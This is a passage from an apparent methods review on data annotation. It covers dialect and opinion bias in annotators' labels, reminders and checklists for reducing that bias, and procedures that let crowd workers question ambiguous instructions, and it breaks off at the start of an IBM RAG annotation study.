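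About 75% of the workers were white, which limits how far the results apply to other annotators. Later evidence on annotators' race is mixed. In the 641-person survey mentioned earlier, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found no significant difference between white and Black annotators in how offensive they rated the five AAE posts. Politics mattered more in a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, where conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive than liberal annotators did.

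Other studies did find differences by race, but not in a consistent direction. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter* (2023) reports that Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators who weren't Black gave content targeting Black people higher toxicity ratings than Black annotators did. Neither finding is specifically about AAE, but together they suggest that a requester can't predict the effect of hiring more Black annotators without testing it.

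### Information about the tweet and reflection on oneself

Sap primed workers with information about the tweet and its author, but did not ask them to look for bias in their own judgement. The instructions mentioned that people's backgrounds influence what they find offensive, but only to explain why the researchers wanted to know workers' age, race and politics.

Dialect information and reminders about annotators' own opinions suit different problems. An annotator who doesn't know that "his ass" can mean "him" needs that information, which self-examination can't supply. If an annotator understands the phrase but looks down on people who use it, the label "African American English" might not help and could even make the judgement harsher. In the 2021 study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the five AAE posts as slightly more racist, though the correlation was only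 0.09. Reminders about annotators' own opinions, the subject of the next section, aim to influence the annotator without adding information about the tweet.

### Later studies of author identity

The priming experiment appears to have no published direct replication. In the closest recent study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from groups targeted by slurs to judge posts containing them. Annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech if the author belonged to the targeted group, and then if the author did not.

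For the n-word and an anti-gay slur, annotators tended to want fewer posts reported when they imagined that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. This supports the idea that information about an author changes judgements, even among people who know the language well. But each annotator judged the same post for both kinds of author, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. Agreement was also very low. The six annotators who judged posts with the n-word had an alpha of 0.17 for imagined Black authors and −0.06 for other authors, so they disagreed about what counted as hateful even with the author's identity specified.

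*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with six transgender and non-binary annotators and posts containing LGBTQ+ slurs. Its definition of harm had 11 criteria, nine of which applied only to authors outside the targeted group, so the instructions built in much of the difference in how posts by in-group and out-group authors were judged. Dorn and colleagues also gave language models information about the author, and asking the models to reason step by step brought only limited improvement. No model had an F1 score above 0.24 on posts with signs that the author belonged to the targeted group. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

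Some requesters prefer annotators not to consider the author. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a project that told annotators not to draw conclusions about a speaker's identity. One sample contained a form of the n-word, and its toxicity depended on whether the speaker had reclaimed the word or meant it as an insult. The instruction avoided stereotyping the speaker but left annotators without the information they needed to decide.

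### Guessing a dialect from words

Sap's workers received a guess about dialect from a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They built it in three steps:

1. They collected 59.2 million tweets with location data and looked up the racial make-up of each sender's neighbourhood in US census data.
2. They averaged these figures across each user's tweets.
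3. They trained a statistical model to learn which words went with which neighbourhoods, so that it could estimate a tweet's dialect from its words.

The model learned real features of AAE. For example, the construction in "I be tripping" was about 12 times as common in its African American collection as in its white one. But Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" and stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. In Sap's data, the AAE estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether a tweet's author reported being African American.

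Dialect priming used the model roughly as its makers intended, but race priming went further by presenting a guess about a tweet's wording as a statement about its author. Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* that the dataset behind the model is "explicitly not intended to infer race". They still cite the priming experiment as evidence that instructions with too little context can lead to racial bias.

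The model can also assign a high probability of AAE to text that isn't in the dialect. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues had three AAE speakers check web texts that the model had classified as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with an estimated probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those at 90% or higher. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The model was built for tweets and probably does better on them, but a requester should test it on the data to be annotated before showing its estimates to annotators.

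A wrong guess could do harm. If a white user mocked Black speech in a tweet that included the n-word, the model might classify the tweet as AAE. Annotators would then read on the race-priming screen that the author was likely Black, and in the note that the word was harmless.

Sap and colleagues suggested in 2021 that requesters could include annotators who speak AAE or understand that its features aren't toxic in themselves. AAE speakers could also provide the reference labels that the priming experiment lacked.

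Researchers can also measure bias by comparing the labels given to texts that differ only in dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports a test of 19 language models as annotators on 35 pairs of texts, each pair with the same content in AAE and standard English. A researcher could give pairs like these to human annotators, tell half of the annotators the dialect of each text, and see whether that half labels the two versions more similarly than the other half does.

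## Asking annotators to examine their own opinions

An annotator can understand every word of a text and still misjudge it because of a strong opinion about the subject. A supporter of gun control, for example, may read a one-sided argument for it as a plain statement of fact. A reminder to consider their own opinions, unlike dialect priming, helps annotators only if they notice a bias in themselves, which people find hard.

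### Comparing opinions with labels

To reduce the influence of annotators' opinions, a requester first needs a way to measure it. *LimitBias!* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2018) proposed one for a task in which crowd workers label statements as biased or neutral. They planned to use ten controversial topics, such as abortion, capital punishment and feminism. Each topic had a main statement, such as "Abortion should be legal", and four opinionated statements from Wikipedia or ideological books, two on each side.

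Workers would do the task in two steps:

1. They read guidelines with examples, then label each opinionated statement "biased", "neutral" or "I don't know".
2. They say how strongly they agree or disagree with each main statement, on a five-point scale.

Hube and colleagues expected workers to call a statement neutral more often when they agreed with it. For instance, someone who wants abortion to be illegal might see no bias in a sentence that calls it murder. Their 2018 paper described the method but reported no results.

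Suppose a worker labels as neutral 12 of the 20 statements that support their own side, but only 6 of the 20 that support the other side. The statements on the worker's side might really be milder, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But if people with the opposite opinions show the reverse gap on the same statements, opinion probably explains it.

However, all 40 statements are opinionated, so a worker who marks every one as biased would get a perfect score. A requester would need to add neutral statements to catch this.

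For *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2021) had 110 Mechanical Turk workers sort 12 statements about gun control into facts and opinions, whether or not the workers agreed with them. Each worker's score was positive if their mistakes favoured liberal statements and negative if they favoured conservative ones. Liberals averaged 0.18 and conservatives −0.12, as expected. But the correlation between politics and the score was only −0.09 and not statistically significant, although it was stronger in some narrower analyses. The 11 politically neutral workers averaged −0.47, so their mistakes favoured conservative statements more than the conservatives' mistakes did.

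Some of these mistakes are also debatable. The reference label for "Gun bans alleviate intimate partner homicide" was "factual", while the label for "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" was "opinion". A careful worker with no views on guns could easily get one of these wrong.

### Attitudes in other tasks

Annotators' opinions also affect their labels in tasks with firmer reference answers. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022), 302 workers in the United States judged how true political statements were. The researchers converted these judgments and the verdicts of professional fact-checkers to a scale of −1 (false), 0 (in between) and 1 (true), then compared them.

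Workers rated statements 0.33 points too high on average. The more they liked the speaker, the more they overestimated, though the correlation was a modest 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in errors. Workers who were more confident in their judgements also made larger errors.

The study found no evidence that workers favoured statements from their own party, but this was not a strong test. A third of the statements came from Australian politics, in which American workers may not have had a side. Three quarters of the 2,742 people who started the task gave up, so those who finished may not be typical.

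Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that annotators' attitudes matter even when the task is to copy a number from a table. Their 2,784 annotators checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, one figure per table. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

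Annotators who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. However, only 1,230 of the annotators completed the separate survey that measured attitudes. Because attitudes can't be assigned at random, some other difference between the two groups might also explain the result.

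A bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators made no meaningful difference. Annotators caught 82% of spelling errors in the figures but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules. This suggests that many were already trying and did not know what they were missing. If so, asking them to try harder wouldn't help.

### Why a warning may fail

In a 2019 follow-up to *LimitBias!*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju tested ways to reduce the influence of workers' opinions. *Investigating and Mitigating Biases in Crowdsourced Data* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) cites the study as evidence that workers with strong opinions produce biased labels, even when they are experienced. Gemalmaz and Yin, who also cite it, report that making workers aware of their own bias effectively reduced it. This is a good reason to try reminding workers of their bias, but neither summary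 gives the wording of the reminder or the size of the improvement.

Any warning to annotators about bias may not be enough, because people tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) called this tendency the "bias blind spot". In their surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American. In another study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading how a bias could have affected them.

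An annotator can therefore agree with a warning and still think it applies to someone else. When annotators check their own reasoning, they may find only reasons that seem good to them. The confident workers in the fact-checking study made larger errors, and they may also be the least likely to think a warning is meant for them.

A warning alone also leaves annotators to work out for themselves how to correct for bias. Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) note in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* that people without expertise may not know about tested ways of reducing discrimination, or may resist them and rely on intuition instead.

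Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested two instructions for reducing bias. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other suggesting that it doesn't. People in this situation tend to find the study that supports their own side more convincing. Telling some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to change that. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this "consider the opposite" instruction reduced the bias much more. A second experiment, about how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar outcome.

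The participants were weighing evidence, not labelling hundreds of items for pay. An annotator might imagine the opposite case for the first ten items and then stop. Still, the experiments give requesters a plausible reason to ask annotators for a specific mental step instead of just asking them to be fair.

### Wording a reminder

Suppose raters score chatbot answers about gun control from 1 to 5 for even-handedness, and the instructions define an even-handed answer as one that describes both sides in neutral language. A general reminder might be:

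> Your opinions can affect your scores. Please be fair and unbiased.

A specific one would give raters something to do:

> Before you score the answer, imagine that it favoured the other side just as much, in the same tone. Would you give it the same score? If not, reread the definition of "even-handed" and score it again.

The second version does not require raters to admit that they are biased. It also directs them back to the requester's rule, so they don't just move the score towards the middle.

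The hypothetical question has to fit what raters are scoring. Raters scoring accuracy should not give a false claim the same score as a true one just because it supports the other side, so a better question for them would be "If this claim supported the other side, would you have checked it more carefully?"

Annotators who are reminded to examine their own opinions also need a definition of what they are labeling. Krieger, Plank, Gipp and colleagues (2021) compared labels for biased language from crowd workers and trained experts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.144 for the crowd workers and 0.419 for the experts. The two groups probably differed in more than their training. Still, the crowd workers' low agreement suggests that many were unsure what counts as biased language, and imagining the opposite opinion would not have told them.

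### Before, during or after labelling

The simplest place for a reminder is in the instructions, before labelling starts. It takes a few seconds to read, but annotators may soon forget it.

Requesters sometimes ask for annotators' opinions at this stage too, and the questions can influence how annotators label. An annotator who has just declared support for gun control might label more defensively, or try harder to appear fair. Beck's team waited a week between their survey and the labelling task to reduce this risk. Hube and colleagues avoided it in their 2018 design by asking for opinions after the labelling.

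A reminder during labelling can appear beside every item, as Sap's dialect information did, or after every 20 items or so. Annotators are then more likely to remember it when they decide, but they may learn to click past it. Extra work can also distort the labels if only one answer requires it. In Beck's experiment, half of the annotators had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the others did. If raters had to write a justification only for scores of 1 or 2, they might start giving more 3s. Requesters can avoid this by requiring the extra step for a random selection of items, whatever the answer.

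After labelling, annotators can review a sample of their own work. A requester could show them the items where their labels most closely matched their opinions, without saying that the labels are wrong. Annotators may find this evidence harder to dismiss than a general warning. However, the review would cost more and could pressure them into changing correct labels.

A requester can also leave the annotators alone and correct for bias when combining their labels. Gemalmaz and Yin developed a statistical model for this. In the gun control task, it gives the probability that an annotator calls a statement factual:

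P(factual) = e^(−*a*[(1 − *p*)(*s* − *c*)² + *pz*])

Here *c* is the annotator's political position and *s* is the statement's, both from 0 (very liberal) to 1 (very conservative). The value of *z* is 0 if the statement is really factual and 1 if it is an opinion. The value of *p* ranges from 0, for an annotator who judges entirely by their values, to 1, for one who isn't influenced by them at all. A higher *a* makes all annotators less inclined to answer "factual".

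With *a* = 2 and *p* = 0.5, a liberal annotator at 0.1 would wrongly call a liberal opinion (*s* = 0.1, *z* = 1) factual 37% of the time, and a conservative annotator at 0.9 would do so 19% of the time. If values influenced neither annotator (*p* = 1), both would make this mistake 14% of the time.

The researchers' algorithm estimates all these numbers from the labels alone, so annotators don't have to declare their opinions. It recovered the reference labels more accurately than the standard methods they compared it with. In simulations, it had the largest advantage when annotators were strongly biased and their values differed widely. It would presumably help less if nearly all annotators shared a view, since few labels would reveal the bias.

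Gemalmaz and Yin cite a 2020 study in which putting annotators with different beliefs in touch with each other did not reduce bias. None of this research compares reminders given before, during and after the same task, so a requester would have to test the timing.

### Correcting too much

Annotators who are told to watch for bias may overcorrect. A gun control supporter who is anxious to seem fair could score answers that favour gun control too harshly. Another annotator might become too suspicious and mark neutral statements as biased.

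Whether scepticism helps annotators depends on how often the AI's suggestions are wrong. Beck's sceptics benefited from their readiness to reject suggestions because four of the seven they judged were wrong. The table uses invented figures to compare this case with a more accurate AI system. The sceptic catches 75% of wrong suggestions but also rejects 25% of correct ones, while the enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 15%.

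| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (four out of seven) | 75% | 71% |
| 5% | 75% | 84% |

Telling annotators to distrust the AI system would help in the first case but could do harm in the second. A reminder about political opinions could also do harm if it makes annotators quicker to see bias in a collection of mostly neutral text.

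Removing one bias can also expose another. Draws and colleagues point out that a worker's biases sometimes make judgements more accurate. In an earlier dataset they analysed, the average worker judged statements from other parties more accurately than those from their own, because workers generally overestimated how true statements were but did so less for opponents. If a reminder made workers as generous to opponents as to allies, they would treat both sides equally but judge less accurately. The requester would also need to correct the general overestimate, perhaps by showing workers more examples of false statements that sound plausible.

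An annotator's strong opinion may also come from knowledge. A person who has received threats might recognise a threat that others miss, and a reminder to set personal feelings aside could make them doubt a correct label.

These are good reasons to test a reminder before using it on a whole dataset, but they don't justify ignoring annotators' opinions. A requester could randomly assign annotators to no reminder, the general version or the specific version, and compare their answers with reference labels for statements from both sides and some neutral ones. Suppose that without a reminder, people mark 60% of the biased statements they agree with as biased, and 80% of those they disagree with. If the figures with the reminder are 78% and 80%, and people label neutral statements at least as accurately as before, the reminder has worked. If they are 90% and 65%, annotators have overcorrected.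 If they are 95% and 95% but people now mark half the neutral statements as biased, the reminder has only made them more likely to call any statement biased.

### A checklist for requesters

Requesters can also change the task so that annotators' opinions are less likely to affect their labels. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts a list of 12 questions that psychologists wrote for business decisions. The requester answers the questions instead of the annotator, which partly avoids the blind spot because people notice bias more easily in others than in themselves. The table lists shortened versions of the questions.

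| Bias | What the requester asks |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Do annotators gain from giving one answer, or from doing as little as possible? |
| Affect heuristic | Could they judge an item by how much they like it? |
| Groupthink | Can they see how other people judged it? |
| Salience | Could an eye-catching detail sway them? |
| Confirmation bias | Do they have preconceptions about the items? |
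| Availability | Does the task call up stereotypes? |
| Anchoring | Could the first thing they see become a reference point? |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information affect their answer? |
| Sunk cost | Do they know at the start how long the task is and what it involves? |
| Overconfidence | Could they overestimate their ability to do it? |
| Disaster neglect | Do they know what happens if they do it badly? |
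| Loss aversion | Do they have reason to fear that they won't be paid fairly? |

Only a few of these questions concern annotators' opinions. The last one, for instance, is about who takes the task and who gives up on it. Clear acceptance criteria would help more there than any reminder.

Draws and colleagues recommend using the checklist before collecting data, while the requester can still change the task. A requester who finds a possible bias can measure it, change the design to reduce it, or describe it in the documentation for later users. In the fact-checking task, the researchers measured the affect heuristic by asking workers how much they liked each speaker. Hiding the speaker's name could reduce it without relying on workers to notice their own feelings, provided that they don't need the name to check the claim.

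The same authors reviewed three years of crowdsourcing research from one conference and found that these biases could have affected most of the studies, but researchers rarely measured or reported them. The review is better evidence that a checklist is needed than that this one improves labels. Requesters have blind spots too. One who shares the annotators' politics may not notice that the examples in the instructions favour one side, so someone with different views could go through the checklist as well.

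### When the requester wants opinions

Reminders to set opinions aside belong in prescriptive labelling, not in descriptive labelling, which is meant to collect annotators' opinions. If the question is "Do you personally find this post hateful?" and the instructions then ask annotators to imagine how they would feel if it attacked the other side, some will report their first reaction and others a revised one, and the requester won't be able to tell which is which.

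The reminder could also lead some annotators to hold back more than others. An annotator from a group that the posts often insult has more personal reactions to set aside than someone the posts never mention. If those annotators moderate their answers to seem fair, the data will understate how much the posts offend the people they target.

A requester who wants descriptive labels can still ask annotators about relevant attitudes to check who took part, preferably in a separate survey or after the labelling. Beck and colleagues recommend choosing a diverse group of annotators and measuring relevant attitudes, since age and gender reveal little about whether someone trusts AI. If 80% of the annotators are AI enthusiasts, the requester can recruit more sceptics or report the groups separately. Each annotator can then answer honestly, and the requester can see how much the overall result depends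 on who was asked.

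## Letting crowd workers question the instructions

Requesters often overlook gaps in their own instructions because they already know what they mean. Annotators are more likely to notice these gaps. Teams of trusted annotators often label a trial batch, discuss the difficult items and revise the guidelines before continuing, but crowd workers rarely get that chance.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) gives the example of workers who are asked "Is there a dog in this image?" and might wonder whether to count a wolf, a cartoon or a wax model. The answer depends on the requester's purpose, since the maker of a self-driving car cares about animals on the road, while an online shop may be looking for toys. Pradhan and colleagues designed a procedure for settling such cases before labelling begins.

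### Find, resolve and label

The procedure has three stages:

1. **Find.** Workers read the instructions and search Google Images for a picture that would be hard to label. They upload it with a short tag that names the problem, such as "toy dog". The requester provides one example to show what to look for.
2. **Resolve.** The requester chooses some of the pictures and clicks to mark each one as something that counts or doesn't count.
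3. **Label.** The software adds these decisions to the instructions, and workers label the images. The requester checks a sample first and can repeat the earlier stages if the labels aren't good enough.

Pradhan and colleagues tested the first stage with two groups of 15 workers, who each submitted one picture. One group saw only the requester's example, while the other also saw everything earlier workers had found.

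| | Working separately | Seeing earlier finds |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible examples of ambiguity | 60% | 93% |
| Distinct kinds of ambiguity | 27% | 40% |
| Distinct kinds likely to be useful | 27% | 33% |

The collaborative group did better on all three measures, but with 15 pictures per group, the difference in the last row is only five useful ambiguities versus four. The groups differed more in how many workers understood the task. In early trials, some workers had submitted ambiguous pictures that had nothing to do with dogs, so seeing other people's finds may have helped workers understand what the researchers wanted.

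Workers also found meanings that the researchers had missed. One submitted an image of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", a term for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter, which the researchers thought was spam until they recognised him.

### Accuracy with each version

For the labelling stage, Pradhan and colleagues wrote three questions and gave each two possible meanings. They tested five versions of the instructions, with nine workers per version of each task. One version had no examples and another had randomly chosen ones. The other three used ambiguous examples from the first stage, as pictures, tags or both. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

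| Question | What the requester wanted | No examples | Random examples | Pictures | Tags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs of any size | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Animals easily confused with dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
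| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Is there a toy dog? | Stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| **Average** | | 72.4 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 |

Random examples raised average accuracy by about 6 points, and ambiguous ones by 13 to 17. The benefit was small when the requester wanted what most people would expect, as with children's toys, and largest when the requester meant something unusual.

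Tags worked better than pictures in all six tasks. This doesn't contradict the surgical experiment, where annotators had to recognise unfamiliar instruments. These workers already knew what a statue looked like and needed to know whether statues counted. A picture shows only one member of the category that a tag covers. The difference between tags alone and tags with pictures is too small to mean much.

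The test probably overstates how well the procedure works. The 40 test images included ambiguous cases that workers had found in the first stage, so the examples suited the test unusually well. The researchers also acted as the requester. The journal version of *In Search of Ambiguity* describes the results as indicative, because the samples were too small for significance tests, and reports that some of the data has been lost. Neither version gives the cost of the procedure.

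### A robot dog in three stages

Suppose the requester wants images of dogs and similar animals to train a model that avoids animals. In the first stage, a worker uploads a photograph of a robot dog and tags it "robot dog". The requester marks it as not counting. In the third stage, other workers see it among the examples they should not select.

Workers labelled only 33% of the robot images correctly without any examples, and 26% with random examples. With the three versions that included ambiguous examples, they labelled between 89% and 100% correctly. Workers also applied the decision to stuffed toys, which those examples didn't include, and their accuracy on the toys rose from 22% to between 89% and 100%. A requester may therefore not have to settle every case separately.

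Wolves and foxes were harder. Accuracy was 37% without examples, 44% with pictures and 74% with tags. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that workers needed more knowledge to tell these animals from dogs. But dogs counted too, so a worker who mistook a wolf for a dog would still have given the right answer. It's more likely that workers recognised the wolf but didn't notice or accept that it counted.

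The new examples may also have made workers too cautious. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 91% and 96% on ordinary dogs, and from 89% to between 76% and 80% on a group of other ambiguous images that the examples didn't cover.

In the two least intuitive tasks, workers given random examples labelled only about 42% of the ambiguous images correctly. Pradhan and colleagues report that even a majority vote of nine workers got these images wrong.

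### Asking during the task

*WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) let workers raise problems while they worked. If the task was to find the release date of "the Harry Potter movie", for example, a worker could ask which film the requester meant or edit the instructions directly. Either way, the worker had to guess the requester's answer. The requester could approve the guess with one click or correct it, and later workers saw the result.

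Manam and Quinn wrote 34 web-search tasks containing 65 deliberate ambiguities and randomly assigned 304 Mechanical Turk workers to five versions of the system.

| What workers could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither ask nor edit | 39.2% |
| Ask, then continue with their own guess | 41.2% |
| Edit, then continue with their own guess | 40.2% |
| Ask and wait for the requester | 62.8% |
| Edit and wait for the requester | 63.7% |

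Accuracy clearly improved only in the versions where the requester replied. Without a reply, good guesses helped later workers and bad ones misled them. Manam and Quinn think these effects cancelled out.

They also believe that accuracy could reach 100% once workers and the requester resolve every ambiguity. That seems optimistic, because workers can't ask about a problem they don't notice. Even with a requester available, workers correctly resolved only 24 or 25 of the 65 ambiguities. Some workers gave the wrong release date for a Power Rangers film, perhaps because Google displayed the Indonesian date without labeling it.

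Workers earned $0.40 per task, plus $0.10 for a correct guess about the instructions or $0.05 for an incorrect one. The median completion time was 173 seconds when workers waited for replies and 136 seconds when they didn't. The greater burden may fall on the requester, who has to be available to answer within three minutes. Editing was faster than asking and equally accurate, but workers often reworded text that was already clear, which gave the requester more changes to check.

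### Collecting feedback for a revision

*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) describes a tool that gathers many workers' comments before the requester revises the instructions. Workers label a sample using draft instructions, and the software selects items that seem to have confused them. Other workers then say whether each item has more than one correct answer. If it does, they suggest a rule for choosing one. Otherwise, they write a test question and explain the answer.

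The software groups the suggestions and lists the most common sources of confusion first. The requester decides what the rules should be, rewrites the instructions and chooses test questions. Sprout turns these into a tutorial and an entry test, following the gated instruction procedure described earlier.

Eleven students acted as requesters and revised instructions for two tasks, identifying pictures of cars and identifying websites about travel. Each student used Sprout for one task and an item-sorting tool without workers' feedback for the other. Two experts, including an author of the paper, scored the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguity they covered, without knowing which tool the students had used.

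For the car task, one expert gave Sprout's instructions an average of 4.0, compared with 2.8 for the others, and the second gave averages of 3.2 and 2.0. Bragg and colleagues call this result weakly significant, but its p-value of 0.11 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the travel task, neither expert found a difference, although students using Sprout wrote instructions that were about 50% longer.

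The experiment didn't measure label accuracy, because each student had a different idea of what counted as a car or a travel website. Most of the students preferred Sprout, though one wanted to settle on a definition before seeing workers' opinions. Park and colleagues (2024) also found that crowd feedback helped 16 machine-learning practitioners notice edge cases when revising a set of labels.

For each task, three workers examined each of Sprout's 300 items and were each paid $0.05 per picture or $0.07 per website. The total was $45 for cars and $63 for travel, before any platform fees. The students had 18 minutes for each revision. In normal use, Sprout would send only the confusing items to the second group of workers, but the requester would also have to pay for the first round of labels.

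### When to take questions

Answering workers' questions before labelling begins makes the requester wait longer for usable labels, but an answer given during the work may change a rule that workers have already applied to thousands of items.

*Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber, Sehgal and colleagues, 2017) proposes a compromise in which requesters post a few sample tasks, collect workers' comments and revise the design before publishing the rest. Manam and Quinn point out that such trials reveal only problems in the sample. If one comment in 1,000 contains a particular ambiguity, a dataset of 10,000 comments will have about ten, but a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one.

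Pradhan's workers searched the web, so they weren't limited to a sample. But they might spend time on cases that never occur in the data or that confuse nobody, such as a picture of a hot dog. A requester could use a trial to find common problems, then accept questions about rare ones later.

Answering annotators' questions can also do harm. In descriptive labelling, telling an annotator whether a comment is offensive could replace the annotator's opinion with the requester's. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), which draws on the experience of more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg, advises limiting immediate answers when a task calls for subjective judgement.

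### What to do about earlier labels

Tseng and colleagues distinguish "updates", which explain the existing rules, from "modifications", which change or contradict them. They say updates should leave earlier labels valid, but after a modification the requester must review and correct earlier labels or discard them.

A clarification can make earlier labels invalid even when it doesn't contradict the original instructions. If the instructions never mentioned robots, a new rule that robot dogs don't count doesn't contradict them. But without that rule, Pradhan's workers had labelled two thirds of the robot images incorrectly. Requesters should therefore check how annotators handled a case before assuming that a clarification leaves their labels valid.

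Suppose annotators have labelled 4,000 of 10,000 comments as toxic or harmless when one of them asks how to label comments where slurs appear only in quotations. The requester decides that quoting a slur isn't toxic in itself. This can change a label from "toxic" to "harmless" but not the reverse, so if annotators marked 800 comments as toxic, the requester needs to recheck only those. Searching them for quotation marks might narrow the list further, though it would miss quotations written without the marks.

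The requester needs to know which instructions applied when each label was made. Tseng and colleagues recommend notifying every annotator in writing when the instructions change and recording the date the change takes effect.

WingIt discards results that workers based on a guess the requester later rejects. This is simple for a short web search but wasteful for a large dataset. Discarding only the comments with quoted slurs would also leave the model with too few examples of this difficult case.

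A requester who can't afford to recheck everything should start with the test data, because errors there distort every later measurement. Training data can tolerate some mistakes. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* argues that models often learn more when each item gets a single, imperfect label than when the requester pays several workers to label it, depending on the model, the workers' accuracy and the budget. But that argument concerns workers' errors, whereas labels made under an old rule can all be wrong in the same direction, and the model may learn the old rule.

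*Let Guidelines Guide You* recommends recording the guideline behind each label, which also makes the labels easier to change later. Annotators choose only the guideline, and the requester decides separately which label each guideline leads to. If that decision changes, software can update the labels without more annotation. In a small test, annotating this way took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling. The method wouldn't help with quoted slurs unless a guideline already covered them.

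*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) addresses incomplete guidelines by having workers explain and categorise the items they disagree about. The requester can then label a whole category at once, although Bragg and colleagues consider this too expensive for large datasets.

Relabelling may be easier when the annotator is a language model. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which a model labels items, researchers evaluate the labels, and the guidelines are revised. A requester could rerun the model on all earlier items after each revision, but would still need to check whether the new labels were better.

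### Asking questions or reading the answers

Workers might do better because they asked a question or because they read better instructions. In Pradhan's experiment, the workers who found ambiguous pictures were not allowed to label the test images. The workers who labelled them asked no questions, so their improvement must have come from the instructions. Gaikwad and colleagues report a field experiment in which tasks revised after workers' feedback produced better work than the original designs.

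WingIt's published accuracy combines workers who asked a question and received a reply with workers who only read what earlier workers had asked, so the two effects are hard to separate. The results do suggest that asking alone is not enough, since workers who received no reply did hardly better than those who couldn't ask.

Asking might still be useful in itself, because people who look for edge cases may become better at handling them. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that workers who took part in the first stage could be better prepared for labelling, but they could not test this with their study design.

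A researcher could separate the two effects by randomly assigning workers to three groups that label the same items in the same order. The first group can ask questions and receives replies. The second can't ask, but receives the same replies at the same points. The third gets only the original instructions. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the added information, and comparing the first and second would show the effect of asking. If the first two groups did equally well, a requester could take questions from a few workers and send the answers to everyone else.

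## Direct and indirect contact in a long annotation project

From May 2024 to May 2025, a team at IBM took questions from seven annotators and used what it learned to improve the materials for 40 others. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. The annotators wrote conversations for testing chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These chatbots search a collection of documents and base their answers on the passages they find.

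The seven annotators in the direct group worked for the same company as the researchers. They could send messages, join video calls and get personal replies straight away. The 40 in the indirect group worked through an outside annotation company, whose representative carried all messages. The representative met the researchers weekly, received their replies in a batch and decided how to pass them on.

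### How the researchers measured quality

Each conversation had several questions, and each question took four steps:

1. The annotator asked the question, and the chatbot retrieved passages and answered.
2. The annotator marked which passages were relevant and searched for others that the chatbot had missed.
3. The annotator had the chatbot answer again from the new passages, then corrected the answer.
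4. The annotator labelled the question, for instance as answerable or unanswerable from the documents.

An easy conversation is a poor test, so the researchers wanted questions that the chatbot got wrong at first. For each conversation, they counted the questions, the answers that annotators edited, the searches and the different relevant passages, and treated higher numbers as signs of quality. These measures are rough, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that a long conversation can still be poor. In a later phase, annotators also reviewed conversations and accepted or rejected them.

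### Similar in the pilot, different afterwards

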